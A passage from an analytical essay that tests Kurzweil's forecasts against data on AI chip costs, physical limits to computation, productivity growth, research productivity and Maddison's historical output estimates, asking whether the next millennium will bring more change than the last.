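The forecast was too high by a factor of about 15 for the largest machines and 1,000 or more for ordinary processors. The 18-month version of Moore's law implies a 10,000-fold gain, which is between the actual gains of the two.

### A human brain for $1,000

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second at each connection. He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing power around 2023. For the years from 2000 onwards, he counted the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. His forecast should therefore be tested against AI chips, which specialise in these calculations.

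Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much computing the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought since 2023. It counts bit-operations, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight. A dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations a second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025. In 8-bit operations, $1,000 therefore bought about 7 × 10^13 a second in early 2023 and 1.75 × 10^14 at the end of 2025. Kurzweil's figure for 2023 was nearly 300 times too high, and it was still more than 100 times higher than what $1,000 bought at the end of 2025.

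Two adjustments reduce his shortfall. Epoch AI's figures are in 2025 dollars, and $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,800 in 2025. The best-value chip in the data, one of Google's, also delivers about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average, although Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made. Together, these adjustments reduce the shortfall at the end of 2025 to a factor of about 25. But the data also understate the shortfall, because the speeds are theoretical peaks that programs seldom reach and the prices leave out the rest of the computer.

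Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. At this rate, the computing power that Kurzweil estimated for the human brain will cost $1,000 sometime between 2033 and 2038, probably 10 to 15 years later than he forecast. He argued that even a large error in his estimate would move the date very little. A tenfold error would move it by three years on his curve, but by nearly six at 49 per cent a year.

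Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. He expected them to reach the same speed by 2010, and the fastest machine on the TOP500 list passed it in June 2013. As with Yak Wax's forecast, the largest machines came closer to the trend because their owners could buy more processors. Kurzweil also said that sufficient hardware would not automatically produce human abilities, so the date when $1,000 buys as much computing power as a brain does not tell us when a machine will think like a person.

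### Better chips and larger budgets

Higher spending accounts for most of the recent growth in the computing used to train AI systems, so that growth is weaker evidence for acceleration than it first appears. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It has doubled every 5.2 months, faster than Kurzweil's curve for these years. Over the same period, the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give about 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and one-quarter from cheaper computing. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

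Epoch AI found that the computing power used for training has grown since 2018 through faster chips (by a factor of 1.41 a year), more chips (1.69) and longer training runs (1.53). Runs cannot usefully keep getting longer, because at some point a developer would do better to start later with better hardware and methods. Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months a poor use of resources, and expects training runs for leading systems to reach that length around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, at further expense.

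Spending has a limit too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI company Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of this growth would take it past $160 trillion a year, more than the world economy's present output. Growth in supply has already slowed from its 2023 peak. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year.

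These figures also allow a rough test of Kurzweil's model, in which the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to spending. Epoch AI's chip data show quarterly spending rising 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. Price-performance growth did speed up over this period: price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But its average doubling time since 2023, 1.7 years, is longer than the one-year doubling time of the 1990s, when people spent far less. AI chips are only part of all spending on computing, so this does not refute the model outright, but it suggests that each further improvement has become more expensive, which the model leaves out.

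### Whether new hardware can replace the old

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but did not think this would stop the growth of computing power. He accepted that every paradigm follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving, but argued that the pressure to find an alternative then brings in the next one, as it had at least four times already. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, with optical, DNA and quantum computing as other possibilities.

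History partly supports this reply. Price-performance kept improving rapidly through vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, which are quite different devices. AI work's move from CPUs to GPUs is a more modest recent example, since both are made of silicon transistors. But in Nordhaus's record, the change from mechanical to electromechanical machines had little effect on the trend, while the arrival of electronics transformed it. And when progress slowed after 2005, no replacement for silicon was ready. Four successful changes show that engineers can find new paradigms, but not that one will always arrive in time or that the next will improve as fast.

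More fundamentally, new paradigms can get around the limits of a particular device but not limits that apply to every device.

### What physics allows

The nearest such limit concerns heat. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least *k*·*T*·ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature (Seth Lloyd, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, 2000). At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a 100-watt machine can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^22 bits a second. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do everything with reversible operations, which destroy no information, so a very different kind of machine could escape the limit.

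Lloyd's own limit applies to any computer, however it is designed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* to change into a distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass as energy for computing. By *E* = *mc*², it has 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

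He stressed that engineers may never get near this limit, and he called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Later work suggests that his limit is too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers it by a factor of 1,000 for a computer that works in parallel and by a factor of a billion for one that works on a single step at a time. With an 18-month doubling time, even the larger reduction means computers would reach the limit only 45 years sooner.

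In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimated the most computing any civilisation could ever do. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant matter is moving permanently out of reach. They imagined a civilisation that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam the energy home. It could collect about 3.5 × 10^67 joules in total. The accelerating expansion also gives space a minute temperature. Keeping a computer colder than this takes extra energy, so the temperature sets a minimum energy for processing each bit. Dividing the total energy by that minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the whole future.

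Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years for any technological civilisation. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would double 400 times in 600 years, growing by a factor of about 2.6 × 10^120. A civilisation that began by processing a single bit would by then have reached the limit on how much information the universe allows it to process.

The next table shows when different trends would reach these limits. Each trend starts from Kurzweil's figure of 2.5 billion calculations a second per $1,000 in 2000. The table assumes that each calculation handles one bit and, for Lloyd's limit, that $1,000 buys a one-kilogram computer.

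| Limit | Doubling every two years | Doubling every 18 months | Kurzweil's curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landauer's limit for a 100-watt machine at room temperature | 2087 | 2065 | 2041 |
| Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer | 2275 | 2206 | 2090 |
| Krauss and Starkman's total, used up by one machine in one year | 2686 | 2514 | 2147 |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives 2250 as the latest date to which an 18-month Moore's law could continue under Lloyd's limit, which fits the middle column. Kurzweil accepted that such limits would become an issue "within a couple of centuries" but said that computing would not approach them this century. But his own curve reaches Lloyd's limit in about 2090. Even if $1,000 could buy a computer with the mass of the Earth, the curve would reach the limit in 2118.

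A thousand years of Moore's law is therefore impossible, whatever the hardware. Yak Wax needed much less growth than that. Lloyd's limit is about 10^41 times the computing power that $1,000 bought in 2000, which leaves ample room for growth of several billion times. This growth could also be slow. At 3.3 per cent a year, the average for CPUs in the poor years from 2015 to 2022, the computing power that a dollar buys would multiply by about 10^14 in a thousand years.

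This is more than the roughly 7 × 10^12-fold gain that Nordhaus found between the clerks of 1850 and the computers of 2006, which is almost the entire gain since 1001. The later traveller could therefore face the larger change in computing by the ratio measure as well as the difference measure. For the broadcaster to be right about computing by the ratio measure, progress would have to stop or nearly stop. If it continued at the recent rate of 49 per cent a year, it would have to stop within about half a century.

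## Whether faster computers mean faster change elsewhere

Computing could improve more between 2001 and 3001 than it did in the previous thousand years. But Yak Wax's objection holds only if the rest of technology speeds up too. Kurzweil thinks it will, because he sees the growth of computing as one case of a law that covers all technology.

### 20,000 years of progress in a century

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of progress was doubling about every ten years, the same doubling time that Adams and Clarke had suggested. This is the basis of his claim that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000 rate.

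The arithmetic is roughly right. If the rate starts at one year of progress per calendar year and doubles smoothly every decade, the total for the century is

(10/ln 2) · (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Kurzweil's larger figure seems to come from counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of about 20,500. His claim that the next 100 years' worth of progress would take 25 calendar years fits the same method (20 + 40 + half of 80). With smooth doubling, it would take 30 years.

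The doubling is much harder to support. Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by the time between "paradigm shifts", meaning fundamental changes in how people do things. He says a shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. But if a shift took three years in 2000 and the time had halved every decade, a shift in 1900 would have taken about 3,000 years. The ten-year doubling can therefore describe only the recent past, and Kurzweil does say that the acceleration is itself accelerating. So his forecast for the century, like his forecast for computing, is based on the fastest part of the record.

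Enough time has passed for a rough check of Kurzweil's forecast. He estimated that the twentieth century's progress would have taken about 25 years at the rate of 2000. By his count, the first 25 years of this century should have brought four times as much change as the entire twentieth century. Even if the rate of progress had doubled smoothly, they should have brought more than two and a half times as much. Yet life expectancy in rich countries and the speed of travel, which both rose greatly during the twentieth century, have risen little since.

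### The chart of paradigm shifts

The main evidence for a general acceleration is Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, which shows the intervals between major events shrinking. According to Kurzweil, the first steps of life took billions of years, and the major shifts of the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals appeared, took tens of millions. Humanoids developed over millions of years and *Homo sapiens* over hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by 2001 a major shift took only a few years.

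In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve. He showed that choosing different events can easily produce a different trend. A list of Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s makes space exploration appear to be winding down. A list that runs from 1776 through the American Civil War, women's suffrage and civil rights to the movements of the 1960s makes moral progress appear to explode in about 1969. Lanier thought that such trends were real but local, and that they ended when they reached their limits or other processes overtook them.

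Modis and other critics added that people remember recent events in more detail. This bias alone could produce Kurzweil's chart. Suppose that important events happen at a steady rate, but an event twice as old is half as likely to be included in a list. The list might then contain events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago. The gaps between them are 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years, which form a straight line on the chart's logarithmic axes, so history seems to accelerate even though the rate of events is constant.

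In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil replied by combining 15 lists of key events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists showed much the same trend. This is a fair answer to the charge that he picked the events himself, but it doesn't remove the bias towards recent events, because all the compilers were looking back from about the same date. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since nobody thinks the Stone Age had as many inventions per century as the nineteenth century. But the chart can't show how much, so it can't support a figure such as a doubling every ten years.

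### How fast different technologies improve

Performance data avoid the problem of choosing events. Kurzweil offers several series besides processor speed, including computer memory, DNA sequencing, the number of internet hosts and wireless communication. He said the power of wireless communication was doubling every 10 to 11 months. These are all information technologies or depend heavily on them, so they provide little evidence of how fast houses or drugs improve.

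Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) covered a far wider range in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They used two classification systems to sort about 5 million American patents from 1976 to 2015 into fields. Patents in the same field, such as internal combustion engines, share a class in both systems. After dropping groups that were very small or no larger than chance would produce, they had 1,757 fields containing 97 per cent of the patents.

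Nobody has measured performance over time in most of these fields, so Singh and colleagues estimated it from the 30 technologies for which such measurements exist. Among these, the ones that improved fastest had the most "central" patents, those lying on many of the chains of citation that link earlier inventions to later ones. The researchers scored centrality from 0 to 1 and fitted a formula:

*K* = e^(6.217*X* − 4.974)

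Here *K* is the yearly rate of improvement and *X* is the average centrality of a field's patents. Ignoring a correction for working in logarithms, a centrality of 0.5 gives improvement of about 15 per cent a year, and 0.75 gives about 73 per cent.

The estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9 per cent a year, for devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8 per cent, for software that manages networks. More than 82 per cent of the fields improve by less than 25 per cent a year, and only 201 improve faster than computer chips, for which the researchers use a rate of 36.5 per cent. The 20 fastest fields all involve software. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a similar range, from 2 to 216 per cent, for the published version of the study.

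| Field | Estimated improvement per year | Growth in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network management software | 228.8% | 148,000 times |
| Engine-control software | 175.9% | 26,000 times |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 35 times |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 3.7 times |
| Non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 3.5 times |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 2.3 times |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 2.0 times |
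| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 1.9 times |
| Candles | 2.8% | 1.3 times |

The highest figures look doubtful. It is hard to say in what sense network software became 148,000 times better in a decade, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured progress in software or clinical medicine. Still, engines now rely on computers but have improved far more slowly than the computers and software that control them.

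The study supports Kurzweil in one respect. Anything that grows by 7.2 per cent a year doubles in a decade, and so does the amount it gains each year. Roughly three-quarters of all fields improve faster than this, according to the curve the researchers fitted to their estimates. If "progress" means the amount by which technical performance improves each year, a ten-year doubling is modest.

But performance can double without changing people's lives much. The study's rates are also constant percentages, so it doesn't support Kurzweil's further claim that the percentages themselves are rising. And we can't infer much about a millennium from 40 years of data, since growth of 2.8 per cent a year would implausibly make even candles a trillion times better by 3001.

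### Bottlenecks

When only one part of a process speeds up, the slow parts come to determine the speed of the whole. Suppose a ten-hour job consists of five hours of computing and five hours of work that computers cannot do, such as waiting for concrete to set or for a patient to respond to a drug.

| Computers become faster by | Hours of computing | Total hours | Overall gain in speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
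| 1 (no change) | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.33 times |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.82 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.005 | 5.005 | 1.998 times |
| 1 billion times | almost 0 | 5 | 2 times |

In general, if computing accounts for a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* becomes, this never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). To get a tenfold gain, computers must take over at least 90 per cent of the work. To get a gain of several billion times from faster computers alone, they must take over all but one part in several billion.

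Computing has bottlenecks of its own. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) calls it "the Great Shame of computer science" that better hardware was not bringing better software, although many people who expected a singularity assumed it would. Ten years earlier, a program on Lanier's laptop had needed about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was much faster in every way, but the indexing had to run overnight.

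Lanier gave several reasons. For many programs, doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the work. If a program compares every file with every other, for example, 100 times as many files means about 10,000 times as much work, so a computer 100 times faster will still take 100 times longer to finish. Hard disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections that carried data to and from the disks. Large programs accumulate old code, which programmers must keep compatible with everything they add.

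Lanier's example is an anecdote from one laptop, and it is hard to reconcile with the patent estimates, in which software improves faster than anything else. Even in 2000 he acknowledged that speech recognition and translation had improved. Since then, developers have built language models whose abilities grow with the computing power used to train them, so his complaint no longer applies to software in general. But his point about parts that improve at different rates still applies, including outside computing.

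One reply to the bottleneck argument is that *p*, the share of the job that computers do, can rise. If it rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the greatest possible gain rises from twofold to tenfold. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that in important parts of the American economy the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than the combined growth of labour productivity and general improvements that help both capital and labour. On their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks onto inputs that improve quickly, but the tasks that remain are weak links, which restrain growth even as machines take over more of the work. The paper is a very preliminary draft, and they warn that its numbers will change.

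### The record of output per hour

If computers were speeding up the economy as a whole, productivity should be growing faster. The most common measure is labour productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour of work. The economist Chad Syverson reviewed the American record in a 2017 lecture, Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* Labour productivity grew by 2.7 per cent a year in the first 25 years after the Second World War and by 1.5 per cent a year from 1974 to 1994. It then grew by about 3 per cent a year for a decade before slowing to about 1.2 per cent.

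The fast decade coincided with the years when the cost of computing fell fastest, so computers probably helped. But at the rate Nordhaus found for that period, the cost of computing fell about 500-fold in ten years, while output per hour rose by only about a third.

Output statistics may miss much of what computers provide, since people pay nothing to search the web or take a photograph with their phones. Syverson tested whether this could explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. By 2017, according to Chicago Booth, the slowdown had reduced American output by about $3 trillion a year. Most careful studies put the unmeasured value of the internet and similar technologies between $100 billion and $200 billion, and the highest estimate was about $850 billion. Productivity growth also slowed in 29 of 30 rich countries, and the slowdown was no worse where information technology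 was more important. The statistics therefore do miss some output, but much too little to hide an acceleration.

Syverson thought the slowdown could end. From about 1890, when electric motors and combustion engines were spreading, productivity grew slowly for 25 years, quickly for ten and then slowly again, before a second surge. Productivity growth in the information technology era had followed the same pattern up to 2017, and he thought the technology might bring a second surge too.

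The delay is typical of technologies that people have to learn how to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this point to AI. They distinguished between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products across society. Methods can advance quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, and they expected that to take decades. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers.

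Those who expect AI to spread faster can point out that it runs on devices people already own and that hundreds of millions of people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that counting users exaggerates adoption, because many users use AI for only a small part of their working time.

Slow adoption is a serious problem for a forecast of 20,000 years of progress in one century, but it makes little difference over a millennium. If every invention took 50 years to spread, a visitor to 3001 would find the technology of 2951 in everyday use. A permanent bottleneck would still limit technology in 3001.

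### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Whether bottlenecks are permanent depends on how easily computers and other machines can replace people. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A standard formula for output is

*Y* = [*a*(*BK*)^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *B* its quality, *L* the amount of labour and *a* a number that sets capital's initial share of income. The exponent *ρ* equals 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution.

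Suppose *BK*, *L* and *Y* all start at 1, *a* is one-third, and *BK* then grows without limit while *L* stays the same. Output never rises above 1.5 if *σ* is 0.5, or above about 5 if *σ* is 0.8. If *σ* is greater than 1, output has no limit, because machines can substitute for the missing labour. A small change in elasticity, from slightly below 1 to slightly above it, can therefore determine whether output has a limit.

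The central question of Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, is whether faster computers mean faster change elsewhere. He defines the singularity as a point after which information technology makes economic growth rise sharply and keep rising. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes one simulation in which the quality of capital improves by 10 per cent a year, labour is constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up. Yak Wax's argument would work in such an economy, as long as nothing else ran short.

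Nordhaus derived six signs that the economy is on this path. For example, productivity growth should be rising, and capital's share of income should be moving towards 100 per cent. For four of the six, the best estimates pointed in the opposite direction. Productivity growth was falling, as in Syverson's figures. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity should not be expected before 2100.

Nordhaus's data predate the current wave of AI, so they don't capture its effect on the economy. In his model, growth accelerates only gradually, and the early signs could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The tests are good evidence that half a century of very rapid progress in computing had not set off a general acceleration by the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about the rest of this century, and he did not use them to rule out a singularity by 3001.

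### Whether research is becoming harder

Steady growth might conceal a different problem, that each advance takes more effort than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling.

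Chip density kept doubling at the rate described by Moore's law, but by the time Bloom and colleagues studied it, each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found declining research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. The country would therefore have to double its research effort that often just to maintain its growth rate.

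This result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the study, questions that benchmark. The objection is strong for chips. After 20 doublings, the next doubling adds about a million times as many transistors as the first did. Measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher is therefore far more productive than before, even though there are 18 times as many researchers.

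Total factor productivity rises when an economy's output grows by more than extra labour and capital can explain. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by constant amounts, whereas economists usually assume that it grows exponentially. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since, so its percentage growth has steadily fallen. Research effort has increased greatly over the same period, so each researcher now adds less to productivity across the economy, even when the gains are measured in absolute amounts instead of percentages.

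To compare the two models, Philippon imagined two forecasters in 1983 who knew only the data since 1947. Both models fitted those years well. When he extended them to 2019, the additive model's straight line stayed close to actual productivity, while the exponential curve rose far above it. Across 23 countries and 129 years of data, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger than the additive model's. A follow-up paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), used a statistical method that began by treating the additive model as unlikely, and the American data still favoured it.

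Philippon found occasional breaks, after which productivity rose by a larger amount each year. Using British income per person for the earlier period, he placed them in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930, and he linked most of them to major new technologies such as electricity. He found no such break linked to computers. The cost of a computation fell by a factor of trillions after 1945, without any lasting increase in the amount American productivity gained each year.

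The table extends these findings to 3001, although no economist would treat the results as forecasts. It starts from the average postwar growth of American total factor productivity, 1.45 per cent a year. The last row assumes that the number of researchers never rises again and that research productivity halves each time total factor productivity rises by a fifth, which is equivalent to halving every 13 years at that growth rate. The first rise of a fifth would take about 19 years, the second 38 and the third 75.

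| Assumption | Growth in productivity, 2001–3001 |
| --- | --- |
| Exponential growth at 1.45% a year | 1.8 million times |
| Constant yearly gains, as in Philippon's data | 12 times |
| Constant number of researchers, with ideas getting harder to find | 3 times |

Output per hour would rise more than productivity, because more productive economies accumulate more capital. In Philippon's model, a 12-fold gain in productivity becomes a 33-fold gain in output per hour. Another break like the one around 1930 would make the figure in the second row too low, and machines that do research themselves could make the third wrong. But the figures in all three rows are far below several billion.

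By the difference measure, the later traveller sees more change even if productivity grows by a constant amount each year. On Philippon's scale, productivity stood at about 2.3 in 2001 and would gain another 24.5 by 3001, more than ten times its 2001 level. By the ratio measure, productivity would multiply by about 12 over that period, so the later traveller would see more change only if it had multiplied by less than that between 1001 and 2001.

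## How technology and output grew from 1001 to 2001

Nobody has measured total factor productivity for the year 1001, so output per person is the closest guide to how much changed over the earlier traveller's jump. The economist Angus Maddison estimated it for the past two millennia, and other researchers now extend his estimates as the Maddison Project. By his figures, world output per person rose about 14-fold between 1000 and 2001, and nearly all of the gain came after 1820.

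### Population and output since 1000

Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, values output in 1990 dollars and allows for price differences between countries.

| Year | World population | World output | Output per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1000 | 268 million | $117 billion | $436 |
| 1500 | 438 million | $248 billion | $566 |
| 1820 | 1.04 billion | $695 billion | $667 |
| 2001 | 6.15 billion | $37.2 trillion | $6,049 |

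These levels imply the following average growth rates:

| Period | Population | Output | Output per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% a year | 0.15% a year | 0.05% a year |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.05% |
| 1820–2001 | 0.99% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 1000–2001 | 0.31% | 0.58% | 0.26% |

The years after 1820 make up less than a fifth of the period but account for 96 per cent of the absolute rise in output per person, or 84 per cent of the rise on a logarithmic scale. Growth was therefore slower than the average annual rate of 0.26 per cent before 1820 and faster afterwards.

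Total output has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since 1820. If it kept growing at that rate until 3001, Yak Wax's "several billion" would be about right by the difference measure. But almost half of this growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from population growth. If population kept growing at its average rate since 1820, there would be more than 100 trillion people in 3001.

The ratio measure requires much less. The later traveller would see another 14-fold rise if output per person grew by only 0.26 per cent a year. At the world's 1973–2001 rate of 1.4 per cent a year, output per person would reach that level by about 2190, and growth could then stop.

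The jump also depends on where the traveller lives. Output per person rose about 48-fold in Western Europe and eightfold in China, but only 3.5-fold in Africa, where the average in 2001 was still below Western Europe's in 1870. If growth is additive, as Philippon found, American output per hour would rise 33-fold by 3001. This is less than Western Europe's 48-fold gain in output per person over the previous millennium, so in rich countries the earlier traveller may face the larger jump, measured as a ratio. If Western Europe's output per person instead kept growing at 1.9 per cent a year, as it did from 1973 to 2001, it would rise another 48-fold by about 2210.

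Some changes, such as the rise in life expectancy, are harder to repeat. According to the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*, a summary of Maddison's work, a newborn in 1000 could expect to live about 24 years, and a third of infants died in their first year. By the end of the twentieth century, life expectancy was 66. To match this rise by 3001, life expectancy would have to reach 108 on the difference measure, or about 180 on the ratio measure.

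### How far to trust the early figures

Maddison warned that the evidence before 1820 is weaker and involves more conjecture. For the year 1000, he gives output per person as exactly $400 in Western Europe, Eastern Europe and the Americas, and $450 in China and India. Such uniform numbers look more like assumptions about the minimum people need to live on than like measurements.

The population figures have a similar problem. Many economists take early populations from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane concludes that for most countries the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. Maddison took his African estimates from this atlas and considered it the best-documented source for the world.

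Even the estimates for 1820 vary widely. Maddison put Danish output per person at $1,274, while figures from the economic historian Leandro Prados imply $645. Maddison thought Prados's method was too unreliable to cast doubt on his own estimates. Historians of wages have also disagreed with him about living standards before 1800, and one series shows the real wages of building workers in southern England falling by 60 per cent between 1500 and 1800. Maddison replied that these workers were only about 5 per cent of the workforce in 1700, and that lists of the possessions people left when they died show that most generations owned more and better things than the one before.

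Later research has filled some of the gaps. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita Maddison Project Database* (2025) describes a version that runs to 2022 and includes all available annual estimates for the years before 1820. GGDC's announcement of the same update, *The Maddison Project* (2024), reports that it covers 13 countries for centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The new estimates show early growth in some places, but the world economy as a whole still accelerated only after 1820. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examine another source of error. Researchers must choose which year's prices to use when comparing countries, and that choice can bias historical incomes even when each country's own growth record is sound.

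A calculation by the economist Paul Romer, quoted in Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, shows that growth must have accelerated, however poor the data are. If income per person had grown by 2 per cent a year for a thousand years to reach $40,000 in 2000, it would have started at a hundredth of a cent a year, which nobody could have lived on.

The earlier traveller's jump is less certain. If people in 1000 produced twice as much as Maddison estimated, output per person has risen only sevenfold since then, and growth of 0.19 per cent a year would give the later traveller an equal jump.

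### What changed before 1800

Medieval incomes grew slowly despite a good deal of invention. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that the heavy plough, the padded horse collar and three-field crop rotation transformed farming in northern Europe. Critics thought he gave single inventions too much credit for social change, but few doubt that the inventions mattered. Jean Gimpel's *The Medieval Machine* (1976) went further, describing a medieval industrial revolution powered largely by water. England alone had roughly 6,000 mills in 1086, when William the Conqueror's officials compiled the Domesday Book.

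At first these mills mostly ground grain. Later in the Middle Ages, according to Roots of Progress, Europeans also used them to saw timber, pump bellows and full cloth (beat it to make it denser). Even in 1600, a traveller from 1001 would have found much to puzzle over. Windmills, spectacles and mechanical clocks all appeared in Europe before 1300. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type by the 1450s, and in 1522 the survivors of Ferdinand Magellan's expedition completed the first voyage around the world.

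A traveller from China would have found less that was new. The Chinese already had printed books and gunpowder in 1001, and the historian Joseph Needham thought that China's technology led Western Europe's from the second century to the fifteenth. Maddison estimated that Western Europe caught up with China in output per person in the fourteenth century and had twice as much by 1820. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz puts the divergence much later and considers incomes in parts of East Asia comparable with Western Europe's in the late eighteenth century.

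Towns also grew. Maddison counts only four European towns that had more than 10,000 people in the year 1000. By 1800 such towns housed 10.6 per cent of Western Europeans, so farmers must have been producing a larger surplus to feed the townspeople.

Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, gives three reasons why all this did not make ordinary people much richer:

- Population grew whenever food became more plentiful, and the extra people had to share a fixed amount of land. World output rose sixfold between 1000 and 1820, but population rose almost fourfold.
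- Much of the growth came from trade, which wars and greedy rulers could destroy. Spanish soldiers and heavy taxes ruined the prosperous southern Netherlands in the sixteenth century, for example.
- Inventors seldom knew why their techniques worked. Europeans had used water power since the first century BC, but its efficiency improved quickly only in the eighteenth century, when engineers began to apply mathematics and systematic experiments.

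The threshing machine shows how much else an invention may need. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, and mills had been doing comparable work for centuries. But separating grain from its husk takes precision, and early machines bruised the grain or broke down. Roots of Progress explains that a medieval inventor would have had no machine tools to make accurate parts, no newspapers to advertise in and no railways to deliver the product. Threshing machines became common only in the nineteenth century, once other industries had supplied these things. Earlier progress therefore made later inventions possible, though it barely shows up in income figures.

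### Gordon's special century

The economist Robert Gordon places the decisive change later and argues that it happened only once. *Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon, 2016) calls 1870–1970 a special century in American life and traces it to a cluster of late nineteenth-century inventions, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. Gordon argues that after 1970 rapid progress continued mainly in entertainment, communication and information, while food, clothing, housing, transport and health improved more slowly.

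The table sets his growth rates for output per hour beside the absolute gains they imply, taking the 1890 level as 1.

| Period | Growth per year | Level at the end | Average gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1890–1920 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% | 6.3 | 0.09 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% | 12.7 | 0.15 |

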